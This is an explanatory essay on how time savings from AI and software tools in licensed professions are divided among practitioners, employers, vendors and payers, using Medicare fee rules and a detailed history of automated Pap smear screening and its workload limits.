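# Who captures the productivity gains when AI assists a licensed professional

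## How a saving in professional time gets divided

In medicine and law, only people with a licence or an equivalent qualification may do certain kinds of work. A radiologist has to interpret the scan, a lawyer has to answer for the documents a client hands over in a lawsuit, and in American laboratories a qualified cytotechnologist examines Pap smears for abnormal cells. For about four decades, companies have been developing machines and software that let these people do the same work faster. Their time is expensive, so saving it is worth money. That money can stay with the professional, or go to their employer, the company that sells the software, or whoever pays the bill.

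Economists ask who bears the burden of a tax, because the person who pays it to the government is often not the one who ends up poorer. The same question can be asked about who benefits when a professional saves time. The cases with the longest record are automated Pap smear screening, computer-aided mammography and software-assisted review of legal documents, all described below. They differ greatly, so comparing them requires common terms and some simple accounting.

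### The four parties, and what a licence does

The practitioner is the individual whose licence or legal qualification the work requires. The intermediary is the laboratory, hospital, law firm or staffing agency that employs or contracts the practitioner and bills for the work. The vendor sells or rents out the software. The payer settles the bill, and may be more than one person. Medicare, the US federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays 80 percent of the set fee for most physician services and leaves the patient to pay the other 20, according to MedPAC's *Physician and Other Health Professional Payment System* (2022). (MedPAC is the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.)

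A radiologist who owns a practice is both practitioner and intermediary, so a saving doesn't have to be divided between the two roles. This arrangement is becoming less common. Hospital systems employed or were affiliated with at least 47 percent of US physicians in 2024, up from less than 30 percent in 2012, according to a staff memo for the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on Health Hearing on May 20, 2026* (2026).

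The first economic effect of a licence is to keep a person in the process. Software may rank documents or mark suspicious spots, and it may outperform the person at some tasks. But as long as the law requires a qualified human to perform or sign the work, the professional's time per unit can shrink without reaching zero.

Licensing also limits the number of professionals. High pay in an open occupation attracts newcomers until pay falls, but limits on entry can keep it high. Economists use the term "rent" for pay above what it would take to attract people into the job. Dranove and Garthwaite (2024) note in *Artificial Intelligence, the Evolution of the Health Care Value Chain* that the number of places in US medical schools and hospital residencies is broadly fixed, so the supply of physicians can't expand much when medicine becomes more rewarding. The average US physician earned nearly $350,000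 in 2017, but some of that reflects long training and skill, so not all of it is rent.

Dranove and Garthwaite contrast physicians with nurse practitioners and physician assistants. If diagnostic AI let these clinicians take over decisions that now need a doctor, each of them would create far more value per hour. But their occupations are easier to enter, so newcomers would arrive, and it is not clear that the clinicians would keep much of that value. The intermediary might keep it instead, as Medicare's billing rules illustrate. When a nurse practitioner bills independently, Medicare pays 85 percent of the physician fee. According to MedPAC, Medicare pays the full fee when the same work is billed under a physician's number as "incident to" the physician's own service. A clinic that moves work from doctors to nurse practitioners and bills it this way pays lower wages and collects the same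 fee.

### The bookkeeping

Take one unit of work, such as one slide or one scan. Before the tool arrives, the payer pays a fee p₀, and the practitioner spends t₀ minutes on the unit at a wage of w₀ per minute. Afterwards the figures are p₁, t₁ and w₁. The vendor charges v per unit, and supplying the software really costs the vendor k. The gain is the value of the time saved, at the old wage, less the real cost of the software. It divides up as follows:

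**w₀(t₀ − t₁) − k = (p₀ − p₁) + (v − k) + (w₁ − w₀)t₁ + (m₁ − m₀)**

The terms on the right are the payer's share, the vendor's share, the practitioner's share and the change in the intermediary's margin. The margin m is the fee less the practitioner's wages and, once the tool is in use, less the vendor's price, so m₀ = p₀ − w₀t₀ and m₁ = p₁ − w₁t₁ − v. Substituting these expressions into the right-hand side cancels the fees, the vendor's price and the new wage, which leaves the left-hand side. Rent, equipment and supplies also come out of the margin, but they cancel too if the tool does not change them. The equation is true by definition, so it predicts nothing, but it ensures that each dollar is counted exactly once.

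Suppose the fee is $20 both before and after the tool is adopted. The tool cuts the practitioner's time from 6 minutes to 4, and the wage rises from $60 an hour to $63, or from $1.00 a minute to $1.05. The vendor charges $1.20 and has a real cost of $0.20. The two minutes saved are worth $2.00 at the old wage, so the gain is $1.80 after subtracting the vendor's real cost. The payer gets none of it because the fee is unchanged. The vendor gets $1.00, and the practitioner gets an extra 5 cents a minute for 4 minutes, or $0.20. The intermediary gets the remaining $0.60, as its margin rises from $14.00 to $20.00 − $4.20 − $1.20 = $14.60.

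A share can be negative. If the payer notices the faster work and cuts the fee to $18.50, the payer gets $1.50, most of the gain. The vendor still gets $1.00 and the practitioner $0.20, so the intermediary is $0.90 worse off than before it bought the tool.

Some parties can also collect more money when there is no gain. Suppose the tool saves no time, the vendor charges $3.00 for each use, and the payer adds $5.00 to the fee whenever someone uses it. The gain is minus $0.20, the cost of running the software. The vendor still makes $2.80 and the intermediary $2.00, while the payer loses $5.00. This kind of extra fee is called an add-on payment, and mammography had one for years.

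When the equation is applied to real prices, p₀ should be the fee the payer would have paid without the tool. Last year's fee is often a poor estimate of this, because fees also change for reasons unrelated to the tool. Medicare's rates for most physicians will fall by 2.31 percent in 2027, and *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, attributes most of the drop to the expiry of a temporary increase that Congress had granted for 2026. Fees also rise more slowly than costs. MedPAC's *Reforming physician fee schedule updates* (2025) gives the increase written into law for most clinicians as 0.25 percent a year, against projected growth in their costs of 2.2 percent. Over five years, that difference reduces the real value of a fee by about 9 percent.

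### Ways of paying for the work

Until someone renegotiates a price, existing contracts determine who gets the saving. The table shows the split for the same tool, with the wage still at $60 an hour. Each row adds up to the $1.80 gain.

| Arrangement | Payer | Vendor | Practitioner | Intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee schedule or fixed fee, practitioner on an hourly wage | $0 | $1.00 | $0 | $0.80 |
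| Hourly billing at $200 an hour | $6.67 | $1.00 | $0 | −$5.87 |
| Fee unchanged, practitioner on a salary with the same workload | $0 | $1.00 | $2.00 | −$1.20 |
| Capitation, practitioner on an hourly wage | $0 | $1.00 | $0 | $0.80 |

A fee schedule is a list of prices per service that a payer sets in advance, whatever the service costs a particular provider. Medicare's schedule covers about 9,000 services and accounted for $92.4 billion of spending in 2023, according to MedPAC. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the programme, assigns each service points called relative value units, or RVUs. Work RVUs reflect the clinician's time, effort, skill and stress, practice expense RVUs cover rent, equipment, supplies and other staff, and malpractice RVUs cover malpractice insurance. CMS adjusts each kind for local prices, adds them up and multiplies the total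 by a dollar amount called the conversion factor. Blake (2026) reports in *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors* that this amount will fall for most physicians from about $33.40 in 2026 to $32.63 in 2027. Doctors generally cannot charge Medicare patients more to make up the difference. According to Dranove and Garthwaite, private insurers mostly build on the same points, so Medicare's valuation of a service also affects what they pay.

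Imaging fees have a technical component, which pays for the equipment and the staff who run it, and a professional component, which pays for the physician's interpretation. Often a hospital owns the scanner and collects the technical component, while a separate radiology group reads the scans and collects the professional component. The work RVUs are assigned to the reading, which is also where software might save time. If the hospital buys the software, it pays $1.20 a scan and the radiology group gets the $2.00 of saved time. A tool can therefore go unbought even when the time it saves is worth more than its price.

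Since work RVUs reflect time, a tool that saves time should eventually lower the fee. Dranove and Garthwaite describe these relative fees as "effectively based on a labor theory of value", and expect AI to change them only to the extent that it changes how long a service takes. But fees adjust slowly, because CMS reviews only new, revised and some potentially misvalued services each year. A committee of physicians and other health professionals, sponsored by the American Medical Association and the specialty societies, advises CMS on these reviews. Until a service comes up for review, whoever collects the fee keeps the saving.

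For 2026, CMS cut the work RVUs of nearly all services not defined by time by a uniform 2.5 percent, reasoning that clinicians get more efficient over the years and that the normal process misses these gains. The figure comes from five years of an economy-wide productivity measure, and CMS will recalculate it every three years, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Dive Into the 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* (2025). The percentage is the same whether or not software has made a service faster to perform.

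Most of the money cut from one service stays in the fee schedule and goes to other services. By law, if changes in RVUs would move total spending by more than $20 million, CMS has to offset them through the conversion factor. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee memo, that adjustment is plus 0.49 percent for 2026. If $6 of the $20 fee in the example pays for physician work, the efficiency cut lowers the fee by 15 cents and the higher conversion factor raises it by about 10. The payer's share of a $1.80 gain is therefore about 5 cents. CMS can also make narrower cuts. In the 2027 rule, it takes 20 percent off the cheaper of an office visit and a minor procedure on the same day, because the procedure's price already covers some of the same clinical work.

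Hourly billing, the traditional method of law firms, has the opposite effect. At $200 an hour, six minutes cost the client $20 and four minutes cost $13.33. The client saves $6.67, far more than the whole gain, because the hourly rate covers overhead and profit as well as the wage. The firm loses $5.87. If it can sell the two freed minutes to another client at the same rate, its loss shrinks to $1.20, the price of the software. A firm with more work than it can handle may not mind much, while a firm with idle staff has good reason to avoid using the tool or to raise its hourly rate. Under a fixed fee for the whole job, the firm keeps the saving until it has to quote for the next job.

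A salary is a way of paying the practitioner, and it can be combined with any of these. If the employer buys the tool and leaves the workload unchanged, the practitioner does the same work for the same money in two thirds of the time. Pay per minute actually worked rises from $1.00 to $1.50, so under the equation the practitioner gains the full $2.00, taken as free time or a calmer day. The employer loses the price of the software but can recover it by adding work, so the practitioner's share under a salary depends heavily on who sets the workload.

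Capitation is a fixed payment per patient per period, however much care the patient uses. The organisation that receives it keeps any saving until the payer resets the rate, as under a fee schedule, but earns nothing for extra services. In theory, this gives it a strong reason to buy time-saving tools. *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), the Peterson Health Technology Institute's (PHTI) account of a workshop with executives, investors, academics and officials, is less hopeful, because most providers have contracts with several payers on different terms, and redesigning care for only the capitated patients is impractical. It cites a survey of 276 organisations with contracts that reward them for holding down costs, in which only a third had adopted digital tools for opioid addiction, a high-priority chronic condition. Because the survey covered tools for opioid addiction, it is a loose guide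 to whether such organisations will adopt software that writes notes or reads scans.

### What moves the split

When contracts come up for renewal, each side's bargaining position affects how the saving is divided. In the first worked example, with the fee fixed at $20 and the wage at $63, the intermediary gains at any software price below $1.80, and the vendor covers its costs at any price above $0.20. Competition between vendors pushes the price towards $0.20, while a vendor without rivals can ask for nearly $1.80.

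Dranove and Garthwaite described the market for medical AI in 2022 as highly fragmented. They reasoned that competition among developers shifts their profits to local health systems. If those systems also face many competitors, most of the benefit goes to patients. Dranove and Garthwaite added that a developer whose product is deeply embedded in a hospital's data and routines can keep a sizable part of the value. The market for hospital record systems also started out fragmented, and four companies came to hold 83 percent of it.

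Pass-through is the share of a cost saving that reaches the payer as a lower price. Under a fee schedule, it is zero until the payer lowers the fee, however many hospitals there are. Hospitals in that position may instead compete for patients with shorter waits, or for radiologists with higher pay. Where prices are free to move, standard theory predicts complete pass-through if many firms compete and any of them can expand at constant cost. For a monopolist facing a straight-line demand curve, it predicts that half the saving is passed through. With demand p = a − bq and unit cost c, the most profitable price is (a + c)/2, so a $1 fall in unit cost lowers the price by 50 cents. If only one competitive firm has the saving, the market price hardly changes, and the firm keeps the saving until its rivals buy the same tool.

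Licensing also affects pass-through, the share of a saving that reaches the buyer. In a competitive market this share is S/(S + D), where S and D measure how strongly the quantity supplied and the quantity demanded respond to price. If both are 0.5, the buyer gets half. If entry limits hold S down to 0.1, the buyer gets a sixth. This figure probably understates the fall in price here, because a tool that saves licensed time also lets existing practitioners supply more.

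Some laws cap how much a practitioner may do in a day, which can stop saved time from becoming extra output. Cytology, for example, has a limit on slides. At 6 minutes a unit, an eight-hour day holds 80 units. If 80 is also the legal maximum, a tool that cuts the time to 4 minutes lets the practitioner finish after 5 hours and 20 minutes, but the laboratory still cannot send out an 81st result without another qualified person. A salaried practitioner gains a shorter day, while one on an hourly wage may lose pay. The intermediary has much less reason to buy the tool than it would without the cap, and whoever can change the cap controls most of the tool's value.

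### When quality and volume change

The analysis so far has assumed that the quality and amount of work stay the same, which is rarely true of real tools. Among the studies that Dranove and Garthwaite review, one found that software cut the time to analyse tissue samples during brain tumour surgery from 40 minutes to 3 with no difference in accuracy. That is a gain in the sense used here. In another, AI reduced the share of breast cancers missed on mammograms from 25 percent to 15, which may be worth far more but is a different kind of benefit. Including it means adding the value of the change in quality to both the gain and the payer's share, since the patient lives with the result. That value can be negative. If a practitioner finishes in 4 minutes by looking less carefully, the equation without it counts the time saved but not the harm to the patient from missed disease.

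Changes in volume can outweigh everything else. Without a cap, the practitioner in the example can do 120 units in a day instead of 80. If there is enough work and the fee stays at $20, the payer's daily bill rises from $1,600 to $2,400. The intermediary gains an extra $0.60 on each of the original 80 units, or $48. It also earns a margin of $14.60 on each of the 40 new units. Even if supplies and equipment take $10 of each margin, the new units bring in $184, so most of the intermediary's gain from adopting the tool comes from the added volume. Whether the payer loses depends on whether the 40 extra services were worth $20 each to somebody.

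Participants in PHTI's workshop expected that, under fee-for-service payment, AI would let providers see more patients with less effort at the same price, raising total spending. This was their opinion, but the incentive predates AI. MedPAC points out that providers profit from doing more of a service whenever its fee exceeds its marginal cost. It cites a 2014 study by Clemens and Gottlieb in which higher Medicare rates were associated with higher volume, especially for discretionary care. Since 2000, updates to Medicare's physician fees have totaled 14 percent, while spending per patient on these services has risen 101 percent. The difference comes from patients receiving more services and more expensive ones.

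Whether practitioners as a group can expect higher wages also depends on volume. When each unit takes a third less time, demand for their hours grows only if volume rises by more than half. In the example, passing the entire $1.80 on to the payer would lower the price by 9 percent, which would rarely bring in 50 percent more work. That would take a price elasticity of demand above 4. If the practitioner's time made up the whole price, the threshold would be 1. A tool that saves practitioners' time also makes them less scarce, which weakens the protection they get from scarcity. They do better where there is already a queue of unread scans or unseen patients, and the extra work arrives without any fall in price.

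## Automated Pap smear screening, 1987 to 2026

A Pap smear is a sample of cells from the cervix, spread on a glass slide. A cytotechnologist searches the slide under a microscope for cells that could indicate cancer or its precursors, sometimes as few as ten among 300,000, and passes anything suspicious to a pathologist. Most slides are normal. To check whether the cytotechnologist searched a slide properly, a laboratory has to pay someone to read it again, so it is easy to speed up the work at the expense of quality.

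### Piecework and the slide limit

In the 1980s, some laboratories paid screeners by the slide, and others set quotas of more than 200 slides a day. The Wall Street Journal exposed these "Pap mills" in November 1987, and Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, credits that article with opening the way to federal regulation. Central Pathology Services in Los Angeles, one of the largest of these businesses, read nearly 700,000 smears in a year, more than half of Southern California's total. It required full-time cytotechnologists to read 100 slides a day and paid them $1 for each additional slide, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lab Closed by State Told to Pay for New Pap Tests*. State inspectors checked 1,103 of its smears in March 1989 and found 234 errors, a rate of 21 percent, against an industry average of about 5 percent. California closed the laboratory, which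 blamed unhelpful officials and media distortions.

The bonus was high for the time. A screener on $20,000 a year who read 100 slides on each of 250 working days earned about 80 cents a slide. Little of the money patients paid went to the screener. A test typically cost $20 to $50, but some laboratories charged doctors as little as $1, using the Pap smear as a loss leader for more profitable tests. California let doctors mark up the laboratory's price, so a doctor who found a cheap laboratory could keep the difference. These prices come from the Los Angeles Times' *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests*, published in April 1990.

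Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). Under the resulting rules, a cytotechnologist may read at most 100 slides a day, over at least eight hours, or 50 in a four-hour day. Each laboratory's technical supervisor must also set an individual limit for every screener and reassess it every six months. Ann Moriarty, who chaired the cytopathology committee of the College of American Pathologists, told Paxton that the original numbers "were just decided upon without any scientific backing".

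Pay rose steeply in these years, though it is hard to say how much of the rise came from the cap. The 1990 article reports that salaries in the Los Angeles area went from about $20,000 to as much as $50,000 in two years, and attributes this to a growing shortage of screeners and a federal limit of 80 slides a day. But the Food and Drug Administration's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* traces the 100-slide limit to a rule of February 1992. California has its own limit of 80, so the reporter may have meant the state rule or an earlier federal one. Pay may also have risen because nine laboratories lost their federal funding between February 1988 and April 1990, and their slides had to go elsewhere. Central Pathology alone had been reading about 2,600 a day, enough full-time work for 26 people at 100 slides each or 33 people at 80.

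The salary figures are also weak evidence, since they come from one newspaper and one city, and "as much as $50,000" describes the best-paid screeners. But their direction matches the theory of a binding limit. At $50,000 a year and 80 slides a day, labour costs $2.50 a slide, about three times the earlier figure. The newspaper reported that the price of a Pap smear had "risen accordingly", so the payer bore at least part of the cost of slower and presumably better work.

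### The first machines

Screeners were scarce and expensive, so two small companies set out to automate screening. Neuromedical Systems planned to rent out its PAPNET machine for $5 a smear. NeoPath hoped its AutoPap would sort slides into normal and suspicious piles for less than $1 each. Both products reached the market, but at first neither took over the first reading of slides, which laboratories had hoped to automate.

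By 1996, laboratories used PAPNET to recheck slides that a cytotechnologist had already called negative. The laboratory shipped the slide to a Neuromedical centre, where a scanner picked the 128 cells most likely to be abnormal and recorded their images on tape. The tape and slide came back two to four working days later. A cytotechnologist then examined the images, and if any cell looked abnormal, the slide went back under the microscope. This added to the screener's work, as well as requiring shipping and paperwork.

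AutoPap came closer to saving labour. CLIA requires laboratories to rescreen at least 10 percent of the slides they have classified as negative, and most picked these at random. AutoPap scanned all the negatives, at six to eight minutes a slide, and chose the ones that most needed another look, but a person still had to examine them. According to *Smear Campaign*, a 1996 trade-press account in *In Vivo*, NeoPath charged laboratories $4 to $5 a test and argued that the machine reduced their exposure to malpractice suits, which some laboratories put at $1 to $3 a slide. By those estimates, even if NeoPath was right, avoiding lawsuits did not save enough to cover the price.

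Somebody else had to pay, and the two companies pursued different customers. NeoPath had four salespeople selling to the big laboratories, six of which did nearly half of all US screening. Neuromedical marketed to 30,000 gynaecologists and other physicians, and planned to advertise to women, who it thought would pay about $35 themselves for reassurance. The College of American Pathologists complained to the FDA that Neuromedical was exaggerating the errors in ordinary Pap smears to frighten women into asking for the test. One California hospital laboratory added $20 to the patient's bill for AutoPap but did not know whether it could collect, because its capitated contracts would not cover the extra charge.

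Under the accounting identity, these machines had no gain to divide. They saved little or no time and cost money to run, so any benefit had to come from better detection. The vendors were losing money too. Neuromedical, NeoPath and a third company, Cytyc, which sold a better way of preparing slides, had combined revenue of $6.7 million and operating expenses of $55.7 million in fiscal 1995. Investors covered the losses, putting roughly $197 million into the three companies through share offerings within about half a year. They were betting on the next product. William Tench, the California laboratory's associate director, who owned stock in both NeoPath and Neuromedical, told In Vivo that laboratories would not be able to afford to do without a machine that handled the first reading.

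### Twenty-two fields of view

In 1998 the FDA approved a version of AutoPap for the first reading of slides, and Cytyc followed with a system built around its own slides. Cytyc's ThinPrep test replaced the smear with a vial of liquid, from which a processor deposits a thin, clean layer of cells on the slide. This made the cells easier for both people and computers to examine. The FDA approved the ThinPrep Imaging System in 2003. *ThinPrep Imaging System*, Cytyc's product labelling, describes how it works.

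1. An image processor scans the stained slide, looks for cells with suspicious features such as dark nuclei, and stores the coordinates of 22 fields of view.
2. A cytotechnologist puts the slide on a microscope with a motorised stage, which moves to each of the 22 fields in turn at the press of a key.
3. If all 22 look normal, the cytotechnologist signs the slide out as negative and never sees the rest of it.
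4. If any field looks abnormal, the cytotechnologist marks it, and the microscope then guides a review of the entire slide, about 120 fields.

The saving comes from step 3, because on a slide with nothing suspicious, a person looks at less than a fifth of what a manual reading would cover.

Cytyc tested the system at four US laboratories over eleven months. Two cytotechnologists at each site read slides by hand and read them again with the imager 48 days later. Three outside pathologists determined the true diagnosis for all slides on which the two readings disagreed, all slides called abnormal in both, and a sample of those called normal in both. The analysis covered 9,550 women. The broadest category of abnormality was ASCUS (atypical squamous cells of undetermined significance, the mildest and vaguest abnormal finding) or worse. Screeners caught 82.0 percent of true cases in this category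 with the imager and 75.6 percent without it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference was 2.6 to 10.0 percentage points, and results at individual sites ranged from 2.8 points worse with the imager to 14.4 points better. The share of healthy slides correctly called negative was nearly the same, at 97.8 percent with the imager and 97.6 percent without it.

The improvement was mostly in detecting the mildest abnormalities. For low-grade lesions or worse, screening with the imager caught 79.2 percent and manual screening caught 79.7 percent. The imager did somewhat better on high-grade lesions, the ones most likely to become cancer, but the difference could have been chance. The machine also failed to read 7.1 percent of slides, usually because of air bubbles, and people had to screen those by hand. MAVARIC, a large British randomised trial that reported in 2011, found that machine-assisted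 reading was about 8 percent less sensitive than manual reading, in relative terms, for the precancers that matter most.

### How the limit doubled

The FDA let screeners who used the imager read up to 200 slides in an eight-hour day, a workload similar to those Pap mills had demanded before 1988. *Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices* (Faison 2012), an FDA scientist's presentation to a federal advisory committee, explains how the agency derived this limit from the same trial. The analysts excluded days with less than four hours of screening and data from screeners whose accuracy fell. They then took an hourly rate at the 85th to 90th percentile of the remaining data and multiplied it by eight, with no allowance for breaks. Faison defended the method for setting an upper limit but not for setting a daily target.

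Nobody in the trial had worked at that pace for a full day. Tarik Elsheikh, a Cleveland Clinic pathologist who chaired a professional task force on the subject, went back to the trial data and pointed out in *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force* that six of the eight cytotechnologists averaged between 4.2 and 6.1 hours of screening a day. The fastest one's daily rate of 230 slides was extrapolated from 4.2 hours of screening, which means about 121 slides were read. At the one site where people screened for nearly the whole day, 7.8 hours on average, the rate was 109. The sites differed in other ways, so fatigue may not explain the whole gap, but 109 is the only rate based on nearly a full working day.

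The trial's timings also left out the work of aligning each slide, checking the patient's history on the computer and entering a result, all of which a cytotechnologist has to do in ordinary practice. Elsheikh puts the slide handling at 48 seconds and the computer work at 43. The table shows the time left for looking at cells.

| Slides in eight hours | Seconds per slide | Left for the 22 fields | Per field |
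|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 288 | 197 | 9.0 |
| 150 | 192 | 101 | 4.6 |
| 200 | 144 | 53 | 2.4 |

Even the last row is too generous, because it ignores the slides that need a full review, which were 22 percent of the total in the trial. Faison puts a full manual reading at 4.8 minutes, which is 480 minutes divided by the 100 slides that CLIA allows. Let y be the minutes a screener spends on a slide when looking only at the 22 fields, so that a slide with a full review takes y + 4.8. Reading 200 slides in 480 minutes then requires 156y + 44(y + 4.8) = 480, which gives y = 1.35 minutes, or about 81 seconds. That is less than the 91 seconds Elsheikh counts for handling and computer work alone. With ordinary paperwork included, a screener could not read 200 slides in eight hours if 22 percent of them needed a full review.

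Few laboratories tried to reach the limit of 200 slides a day. Elsheikh reports a 2010 survey of 31 laboratories with 312 screeners, in which every hospital laboratory averaged 100 or fewer imaged slides per screener a day, and 88 percent of the others averaged 120 or fewer. Few of the big commercial laboratories, where pressure for volume was probably greatest, took part in the survey. Moriarty told Paxton that most studies found productivity gains of 30 to 50 percent, well below the doubling the limit allowed. She had also heard rumours of owners telling staff that they couldn't leave until they had done their 200 slides, but she knew of nobody who practised that way.

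### What happened when screeners sped up

In a 2010 study, Elsheikh and colleagues tested the effect of pace on three cytotechnologists using the ThinPrep imager. Over eight weeks, the cytotechnologists screened slides first at their usual pace, then as fast as they thought they could without hurting quality, and finally 15 percent faster still. Average output rose from 87 slides a day to 118.

The share of slides the screeners called abnormal fell from 10.4 percent to 8.3 percent. The share of mild ASCUS-type findings that tested positive for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancer, rose from 47.6 percent to 58.6 percent. The screeners had become stricter about what they called abnormal, rather than seeing slides from healthier women. Some of the cases they let go were probably real, not harmless oddities. They had also spent less time on each field and sent fewer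 slides to full review.

A screener found about 9.0 abnormal slides a day when reading 87 slides and about 9.8 when reading 118. The laboratory could bill for all 31 additional slides, but they produced fewer than one additional finding, where the original rate would have produced about three.

Three people in one laboratory is a very small sample, and eight weeks may be too short to adapt to a faster pace. The phases also came in a fixed order, so anything else that changed over the two months would look like an effect of speed. A second study with the same design lends some support to the result. It followed three other screeners on the rival FocalPoint system, which shows ten fields instead of 22, and found that abnormal calls fell from 15.5 percent to 10.5 percent as output rose from 77 slides a day to 114. A review of earlier studies, which Elsheikh also cites, found that the imager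 improved the detection of high-grade disease at workloads of 60 to 103 slides a day but not above that.

### Counting slides

Before 2010, many laboratories counted each imaged slide once toward a screener's workload, whether or not it needed a full review, and inspectors from different bodies disagreed about whether that was right. In 2010, the FDA's *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload* set three weights. A slide counts as half if the screener reviews only the selected fields, as one if the screener reads the whole slide manually, and as one and a half if the screener does both. A screener's total may not exceed 100 in a workday of at least eight hours.

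For example, a screener might read 15 conventional smears and 20 liquid-based slides by hand, review only the selected fields on another 60 slides, and do both reviews on 20 more. Those 115 slides count as 15 + 20 + 30 + 30 = 95, just inside the limit.

The new weights reduced the number of slides a screener could review. If 22 percent of slides receive a full review, as in the trial, the average imaged slide counts as 0.72, and a screener reaches the limit at about 139 slides instead of 200. The FDA's time estimates would have justified weights nearer 0.3 and 1.3, which would bring the limit back to about 200 for the same mix. According to Faison, the agency chose the rounder numbers because they were simpler and safer.

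The FDA's weights also give a screener under pressure for volume a reason to decide that a doubtful cell is normal, because sending a slide to full review triples its weight. Elsheikh notes that the literature includes laboratories where only 3 percent of slides got a full review. His task force, whose recommendations four professional societies endorsed in 2011, therefore set a minimum for full review of 15 percent of slides, or twice the laboratory's rate of abnormal findings if that is higher. It also recommended that a laboratory's average workload stay at or below 70 slides a day by the FDA's count. That equals 100 physical slides when a fifth go to full review, so after two decades of automation the recommended limit on the average matched the maximum CLIA had set for reading by hand.

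### Dividing the money

Medicare pays $26.61 for a liquid-based Pap test imaged by a machine (billing code CPT 88175), according to PayerPrice's *CPT 88175 Fee Schedule* (2026). The Arkansas Department of Health's *Table B* (2024) lists the same price for the imaged test, $20.26 for a liquid-based test read entirely by hand, and $17.76 for a conventional smear. The payer therefore pays $6.35 more for the imaged liquid-based test than for the hand-read one, even though the imaged test uses less labour.

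It was initially unclear whether laboratories were entitled to the higher fee. The code described an automated screening followed by "manual rescreening", and a cytotechnologist who looks at only 22 fields has not rescreened the slide. In 2006 the American Medical Association's coding manual added the words "or review". AAPC's *Pap-Code Change Means You'll Collect Proper Pay for Review* (2006), a newsletter for medical coders, explained that a laboratory could now collect about $7 extra whether the screener saw the whole slide or only selected parts.

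Laboratory fees have no equivalent of work RVUs, so no committee reviews how long a cytotechnologist takes. Medicare bases its laboratory fees on what private insurers pay. Competition among laboratories for insurers' contracts can lower those prices, but Medicare's fees follow slowly. According to CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2026 Annual Update for Clinical Laboratory Fee Schedule* (2025), the next round of price reports was to use data from the first half of 2019, and a minimum fee of $18.54 applies to Pap tests in any case. According to PayerPrice, private insurers pay average rates between $25.59 and $38.99 for the imaged test, so they have not bargained the difference away.

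To fill in the rest of the identity, we need the value of the time saved. The two Los Angeles salaries, $20,000 in 1988 and $50,000 in 1990, come to roughly $27 and $60 an hour after adjustment for consumer prices to 2026, or $0.45 and $1.00 a minute. This is a crude wage estimate, but the range is wide enough to be useful. A manual reading at the legal limit takes 4.8 minutes. A 30 percent productivity gain saves 1.1 minutes a slide, and the full doubling saves 2.4, so the labour saved is worth between $0.50 and $2.40 a slide.

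The vendor's price for the imager is the other missing figure. The nearest guide is AutoPap's 1996 price of $4 to $5, so the table uses $4.50. The vendor's real cost per slide is still k, and wages stay the same.

| Share of the gain, per slide | Low value of time | High value of time |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | −$6.35 | −$6.35 |
| Vendor | $4.50 − k | $4.50 − k |
| Practitioner | $0 | $0 |
| Intermediary (the laboratory) | $2.35 | $4.25 |
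| **Total gain** | **$0.50 − k** | **$2.40 − k** |

The first line of the table is the most certain. Even if labour cost $60 an hour, the imager would have to save more than six minutes a slide to save $6.35, and a full manual reading at the legal limit takes only 4.8 minutes. The payer therefore paid the full value of the labour saved plus several dollars more. The split between vendor and laboratory is much less certain. Together they had $6.85 to $8.75 a slide to share, before the vendor's costs. If the vendor charged $8, it received most of that money, and some laboratories lost money on each slide.

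Cytyc also earned money on the test itself, charging $8 to $10 for each ThinPrep kit in 1996, plus $35,000 for the processor. This cost doesn't affect the comparison above, because laboratories pay it whether or not they image the slide. But it suggests that a large part of the fee for any liquid-based test goes to the supplier before the laboratory pays anyone to read the slide.

Elsheikh estimated that US laboratories handled more than 55 million Pap tests a year and used imagers for 50 to 65 percent of them. If every payer had paid the extra $6.35 per imaged test that Medicare did, the added cost would have been $175 million to $227 million a year.

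Payers got something for the higher fee if detection improved. In the approval trial, about 7.3 percent of women had a true abnormality, so a 6.4-point gain in sensitivity means 4.6 more cases found per thousand slides. At $6.35 a slide, each additional case cost about $1,370, and most were in the mildest category, which often clears up without treatment. Whether that price is fair depends on the value of earlier detection and on the laboratory's pace. A laboratory that used the imager to push its screeners well above 100 slides a day could lose the extra sensitivity and still bill the higher fee. Neither the insurer nor the patient could tell from the bill how fast the laboratory worked.

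### The cytotechnologists

The table assumes that wages stay the same, so the practitioner's share is zero, but it would be small under most assumptions. A 10 percent raise would cost the laboratory around 20 cents per slide, given the time a screener still spends on each one. The 1988 law had made screeners scarcer by cutting the number of slides each could read, and the imager and its higher limit eased that scarcity by letting each screener read more.

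The number of cytologists (the newer name for cytotechnologists) taking the main proficiency test for Pap screening fell by 38 percent between 2005 and 2022, according to *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* (Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues, 2025). A productivity gain of 30 to 50 percent lets a laboratory read the same volume with 23 to 33 percent fewer people, so the imagers could explain much of the decline. Changes in screening probably account for a good part of it too. Many women used to have a Pap test every year, but since 2012 US guidelines have advised most women to have one every three years, or every five if they combine it with an HPV test. An HPV test looks for viral DNA, so no one has to search a slide. It also pays better, at $35.09 in the Arkansas table.

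Laboratories nevertheless report that they can't find enough cytologists, because fewer people are entering the occupation. A shortage normally pushes pay up, as it did in 1990, but laboratories can now buy a faster machine instead of raising pay.

### Genius

That machine is the Genius Digital Diagnostics System from Hologic, which now owns the ThinPrep line. The FDA cleared it in early 2024. It captures the whole slide in an image of more than six billion pixels, and a neural network picks out the cells that matter most. The cytologist sees them on a screen in a gallery of five rows, with six images in each row and six more in reserve. Most rows show possible abnormalities, grouped by type, and the last shows infections. The cytologist can zoom in anywhere on the full image and goes back to the glass slide only when still in doubt.

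In the study behind the clearance, cytologists and pathologists using Genius caught 81.5 percent of high-grade lesions or worse, compared with 77.9 percent using the older ThinPrep imager and about 74 percent by hand. They also raised more false alarms, calling 3.3 percent of truly negative slides a low-grade lesion or worse, compared with 1.8 percent by hand. Individual cytologists' median review times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds, and the FDA found almost no relation between a cytologist's speed and accuracy. But the study included only 12 cytologists, and none was told to hurry, so the finding is weak evidence of what would happen under pressure to review more slides.

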